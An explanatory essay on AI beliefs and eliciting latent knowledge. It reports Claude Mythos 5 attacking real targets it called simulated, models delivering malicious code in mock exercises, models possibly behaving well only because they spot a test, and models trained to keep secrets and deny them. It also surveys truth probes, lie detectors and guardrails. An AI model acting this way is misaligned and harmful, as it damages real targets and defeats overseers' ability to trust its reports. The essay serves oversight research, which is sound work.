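In July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein credit a language model with beliefs only if it has internal representations and stable dispositions to act on them. They find good evidence for the representations but leave open whether language models have the dispositions.

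The evidence about Mythos 5's internal representation is limited. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into descriptions in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. But the tool can produce unfounded descriptions, and interpreting this result requires knowing how often it produces similar ones when a model really is in a simulation. Anthropic edited transcripts, which changes many things at once, and did not report editing the activations themselves.

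Mythos 5's behavior is mixed evidence of what it believed. The clarifications didn't change what it did, but that could mean either that it had no belief about the maintainer or that it didn't care whether the maintainer was real. An agent that doesn't care whether its victims are real will attack under either belief. A better test is an action that even an indifferent agent would take only if it thought the setting was fake. Anthropic's transcript contains a small example: Mythos 5 called a real payment page simulated and entered a standard test card number, which is unlikely to work at a real checkout.

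But its answers shifted for reasons unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note. Its acknowledgements fell almost to zero after it first summarised its work, then jumped to about 40% after the second summary. Whether a model's answers match what it represents is a separate problem. So "it believed it was in a simulation" seems roughly true of Mythos 5 at some moments, but misleading if taken to mean that one steady belief explains the whole attack. The claim is false of Opus 4.7 and closer to literally true of the research model, whose actions changed with the belief written into its reasoning.

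### Models that suspect a test

A model can suspect that its surroundings are fake, or that someone is testing how it behaves. These suspicions seem to have opposite effects. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it had described the systems or the people as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) generally don't attack.

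This makes progress hard to measure. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 mock exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may behave better, or may just be better at recognising the test. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for a different reason. It tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it had written, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

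A model may also be able to work out more than it writes in its reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment, though the question may have prompted the idea.

Models sometimes suspect a simulation during real work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for its internal traffic. One plausible reason is that many training environments are simulations, as Anthropic points out about its own, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. The assumption is right in those environments, but that doesn't show that the model can tell a simulation from a real system, because it would have assumed the same in a real one.

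More realistic simulations would not fix this, since they would make the two settings even harder to tell apart. Another approach is to teach a model to stop when it can't finish a task legitimately, whether or not the setting is real. Anthropic had early versions of such training tasks, which set impossible goals and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It didn't use them to train the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

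## The SmartVault problem: getting a model to report what it knows

Claude Mythos 5 gave different answers about its surroundings depending on when and how researchers asked, so its answers were a poor guide to what it represented. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already asked how to train a model to report what it represents when nobody can check its answers. Its main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond.

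The SmartVault operates a building full of sensors, locks and other machinery. Its core is a predictor that uses the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A search program runs many plans through the predictor, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best.

Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video alone. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does this, and one in ten of the others really protects the diamond. Then about 1% of the plans with a reassuring video have a false one. If thieves become so skilled that only one in 1,000 of the other plans works, the share rises to about half. Unlike in the *Doom* agent's trick with the fireballs, the predictor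 here is correct about what the camera will show.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the theft, because predicting the later images requires working out what happens to the camera. Its internal state may therefore represent the theft even though the video doesn't show it. More cameras would help, but a clever enough plan could fool those too.

The argument is weaker for a glass copy that looks the same as the diamond to every camera. The predictor can get every image right without distinguishing the two, just as MuZero can plan without distinguishing two lifts of equal value. If the predictor doesn't distinguish them, there is no knowledge to extract. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to cases where the predictor has the knowledge.

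### Two reporters with the same score

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a *reporter* that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted video and the actions.

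| Situation | Diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and its edges show | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief alters the camera's memory by a method unknown to people | No | No | Yes | No |

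Both reporters get a perfect score in training, because people chose situations they could judge correctly. More examples of the same kind would not separate them. Adding the last situation would make things worse, since the people labelling it would write "yes" and reward the human simulator. As with the sequence 1, 2, 4, which reporter training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, and nobody knows which one it would favour.

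### Two remedies and how they could fail

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method, because they want something that will still work when AI systems are far more capable than people. A method rejected this way could still work most of the time.

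One remedy is to have the person who fools the camera label the training examples. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. A human operator exploits flaw 9, while a person watching the video checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator knows the video is misleading and labels the example correctly, so a reporter that simulates the watcher gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

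The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough watcher, who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on every training example. But if the SmartVault later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, even the thorough watcher would miss it, and so would the reporter.

Another remedy is to penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor infers that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes the final images. The direct translator can use that earlier result, while the human simulator seems to need the whole video.

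The breaker now imagines a thief who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors a reporter that will miss the theft.

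### When the model has no concept of a diamond

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The mapping is easy if the predictor records what is at each point in space, but it gets longer if the predictor computes with atoms, or with fields from which atoms emerge. This also undermines preferring the simplest reporter, because the direct translator gets more complicated as the predictor moves further from human concepts, while the human simulator only has to be as complicated as human reasoning.

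Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which a network's internal quantities don't correspond to any concept people would recognise. They still think the question about the diamond should have a correct answer because it is so concrete, though other questions may not have one.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines a similar problem for an agent's goals. An agent that learned classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

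De Blanc's proposal is to translate the states. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ maps each state s of the new model to a state of the old one, then the value of s is

U(φ(s)).

The map can also divide a new state between several old ones, and the new state's value is then the average of theirs. To find φ, a program searches for maps in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and measures how far the result is from the original model's direct prediction. It makes the same comparison for predicted sensor readings.

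In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four squares, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |

If the agent's goal was to stand at the right end, the translation works, since square 5 gets a value of 1 and the others get 0. But if its goal was old square 3, new square 4 gets a value of 1 and the middle square gets 0.496. The question of whether the middle square is "really" old square 3 has no right answer, so a reporter that had to answer yes or no would mislead people either way. Even "50%" could mislead them, because they could take it to mean uncertainty about where the agent is.

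The method could also reproduce the SmartVault problem. Suppose an old model has two states, "diamond there" and "diamond gone", and its camera always shows the truth. A new model adds a third state, "diamond gone, false picture". If φ translated this state as "diamond gone", the old model would predict a picture of an empty pedestal, but the camera shows a diamond. "Diamond there" fits the picture better, so φ would choose that translation and act as a human simulator, giving full value to a vault with a false picture. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point, calls it ad hoc, and notes that it is impractical for large models.

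### Looking for truth in the activations

Researchers can look for a representation of truth inside a language model instead of training a reporter. A *truth probe* works like the probes that read Othello-GPT's board, except that it learns from statements labelled true or false.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt two such methods for Meta's LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other topics correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements only to between 53% and 60%.

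The other method needs no labels. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, to which the probe assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and trains it to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

This rewards a probe for giving confident answers and two probabilities that add up to 1. The probes met both conditions but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Most had learned only to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

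Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency cannot distinguish truth from other properties. A probe for whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" would pass the same test, because the probability that the statement has this property and the probability that it doesn't also add up to 1. Labels don't solve the problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are commonly believed. A probe trained on them could learn to detect common belief, which would in effect make it a small human simulator.

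Mallen, Brumley and colleagues got better results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high, as in 12 + 34 = 56.

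The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The best kind of probe scored 0.79, which closed 75% of the gap between a probe that reproduced Bob's errors (0.53) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87). Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output.

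Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needed no examples of wrong answers. It learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It worked less well on three datasets where the models answered Bob and Alice similarly, which suggests it was not just detecting the name.

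This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But people know the answers to all these questions, so the probes could have been tracking what a well-informed person would say. The SmartVault problem requires separating truth from human belief, not just from the model's output, and that is harder to test because someone has to know the truth to score the probe.

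### Lie detectors in 2026

If a model represents a statement as false and asserts it anyway, a truth probe could serve as a lie detector. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this idea for the UK AI Security Institute. They told 31 models to lie and found that four detectors worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One kind of model represented its user as female. It translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée", but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

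Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. The best of the three was a probe that read the model's activations as it answered "Did you lie?" It still scored 0.85 when the researchers put the gender secret in the prompt, so training seems to have made the lie harder to detect.

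A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82. But the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning showed the secret belief, which gave this detector an advantage. Some such selection is hard to avoid, because researchers testing a lie detector must already know what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might be useful as one auditing tool among several but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

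von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked what such probes really detect. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the easier test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the harder test, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt.

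They also separated truth from obedience. One prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
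| Trained on simple facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.03 means the probe nearly always rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The new probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because some of its training examples had prompts that ordered the model to answer wrongly. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because it wasn't trained on them. Other confusions probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

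*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) points out that even a perfect lie detector would miss deception that involves no false statement. For example, a SmartVault could truthfully report "The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal" after a thief has stolen the diamond.

A different approach is to tell the model during training how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong answers to one-digit sums, and included in each prompt a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen, for an evaluator that could not be swayed. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, while a model trained without the labels accepted 47.9%.

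For the SmartVault, the equivalent would be to train the model with evaluators who miss some thefts, then ask it for the answer that would satisfy an evaluator who misses none. The evidence for this approach is still limited. Three of the nine training runs failed to learn the distinction. In another experiment, on political balance, the labels reduced the damage from biased training data, but the model was more balanced before any of this training (82.0% against 64.8%).

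### Letting a world model veto plans

Some researchers want to use a world model as a safety check on other AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that forms theories about the world but doesn't act in it. As Worden describes the proposal, its world model assigns probabilities to competing theories, and a second part uses them to answer questions. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a guardrail could block the action if the chance was too high.

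Keeping several theories can help the guardrail catch unsafe plans. Suppose it blocks any plan with more than a 1% chance of losing the diamond. If the model gives a 90% probability to the theory that a plan protects the diamond and 10% to the theory that it fools the camera, the guardrail blocks the plan. If the model used only its most probable theory, the guardrail would approve it.

But the two theories predict the same video, so watching more of it would leave the odds at 9 to 1. The model needs other evidence about how the plan works. If none of its theories includes that way of fooling the camera, it will give theft a low probability, and nothing in its output will show that a theory is missing. Similarly, 1,000 weather scenarios from one network can all miss the same storm.

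Worden supports using world models as guardrails but doubts that a model of the physical world would be enough, because AI systems also cause harm through people. A purely physical model might fail to flag an email that persuades the vault's guard to take the night off. Worden thinks Bengio probably intends to include the social world, although the proposal doesn't define the model's scope.

A human simulator can falsely report that the diamond is safe without any motive to lie, because its training rewarded the answers that people would give. A supporter of systems that take no actions could argue that they have no plans of their own to protect, and so no reason to lie, but that would remove only one source of false answers.

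Worden's solution is to build the world model with conventional software or symbolic AI instead of a neural network, so that people define its concepts. "Diamond in the vault" would then be a variable that somebody wrote down, so nobody would have to search for it in the activations. But the model would miss any attack that relies on something its designers left out. De Blanc makes the related point that an agent that can never revise its concepts is not very powerful.

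A cautious designer could have such a model reject every plan it cannot follow. This would block many good plans along with the bad ones. Christiano and colleagues also worry that if plans beyond human understanding work much better, someone will have a strong incentive to use them anyway.
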